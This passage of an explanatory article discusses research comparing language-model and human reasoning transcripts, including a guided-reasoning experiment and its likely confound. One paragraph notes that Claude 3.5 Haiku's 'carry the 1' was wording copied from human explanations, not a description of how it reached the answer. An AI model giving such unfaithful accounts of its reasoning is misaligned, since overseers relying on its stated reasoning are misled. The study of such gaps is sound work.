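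These examples are striking, but the people and models worked under unequal conditions. People could search the web and take notes, and the person who discussed healthcare spent part of the transcript describing a search. The person with the chessboard may have seen the puzzle before. People also leave much unsaid, so their thinking may include elements that don't appear in the transcripts. Kargupta and colleagues present the human transcripts as illustrations, not as a benchmark.

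The researchers also tested whether the reasoning structures associated with success help to produce it. For each type of problem, they instructed the models to follow the sequence of elements most closely linked with correct answers. These sequences came from the models' own texts, so the test was not an attempt to make models reason like people. Averaged over problem types, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by 22.5% relative to its earlier level, and on dilemmas it rose by 60%. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a very small model, lost more than half its accuracy. On design problems, every model's accuracy fell to zero.

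The gains suggest that larger models can use structures they do not adopt by themselves, though part of the improvement may be due to chance. The researchers chose about equal numbers of problems that each model had previously got right and wrong, so each model started near 50%, and a relative gain of 60% would take it to 80%. A model with an 80% chance of solving any problem of a certain type would also rise from 50% to about 80% on such a sample if it tried again without instructions. Comparing the results with unguided second attempts would show how much the instructions contributed.

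### Shared steps and borrowed words

How closely a model's reasoning resembles a person's depends on the task and on the level of detail at which they are compared. When a calculation is too long for a model to finish in one forward pass, its written steps can serve the same function as the steps a person says aloud, and at this level the two can reasonably be called the same kind of process. But the model may retrieve each intermediate result in a way that has nothing in common with human memory.

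When a model can do a short sum without writing out the steps, "carry the 1" may be a phrase copied from human explanations rather than a description of how the model got the answer, as it was for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The match in effort between models and people cannot rule this out, because a model that copies the wording of the school method will also produce reasoning of much the same length.

The resemblance is hardest to judge on open-ended problems. Researchers coding a transcript give "this surprises me" the same code whether a person or a model produced it, although the person may be reporting a feeling and the model may be continuing a familiar kind of text. To find out whether the words serve a similar function in both, researchers would have to give the person and the model the same unexpected result and see whether the remark leads to the same change of plan.
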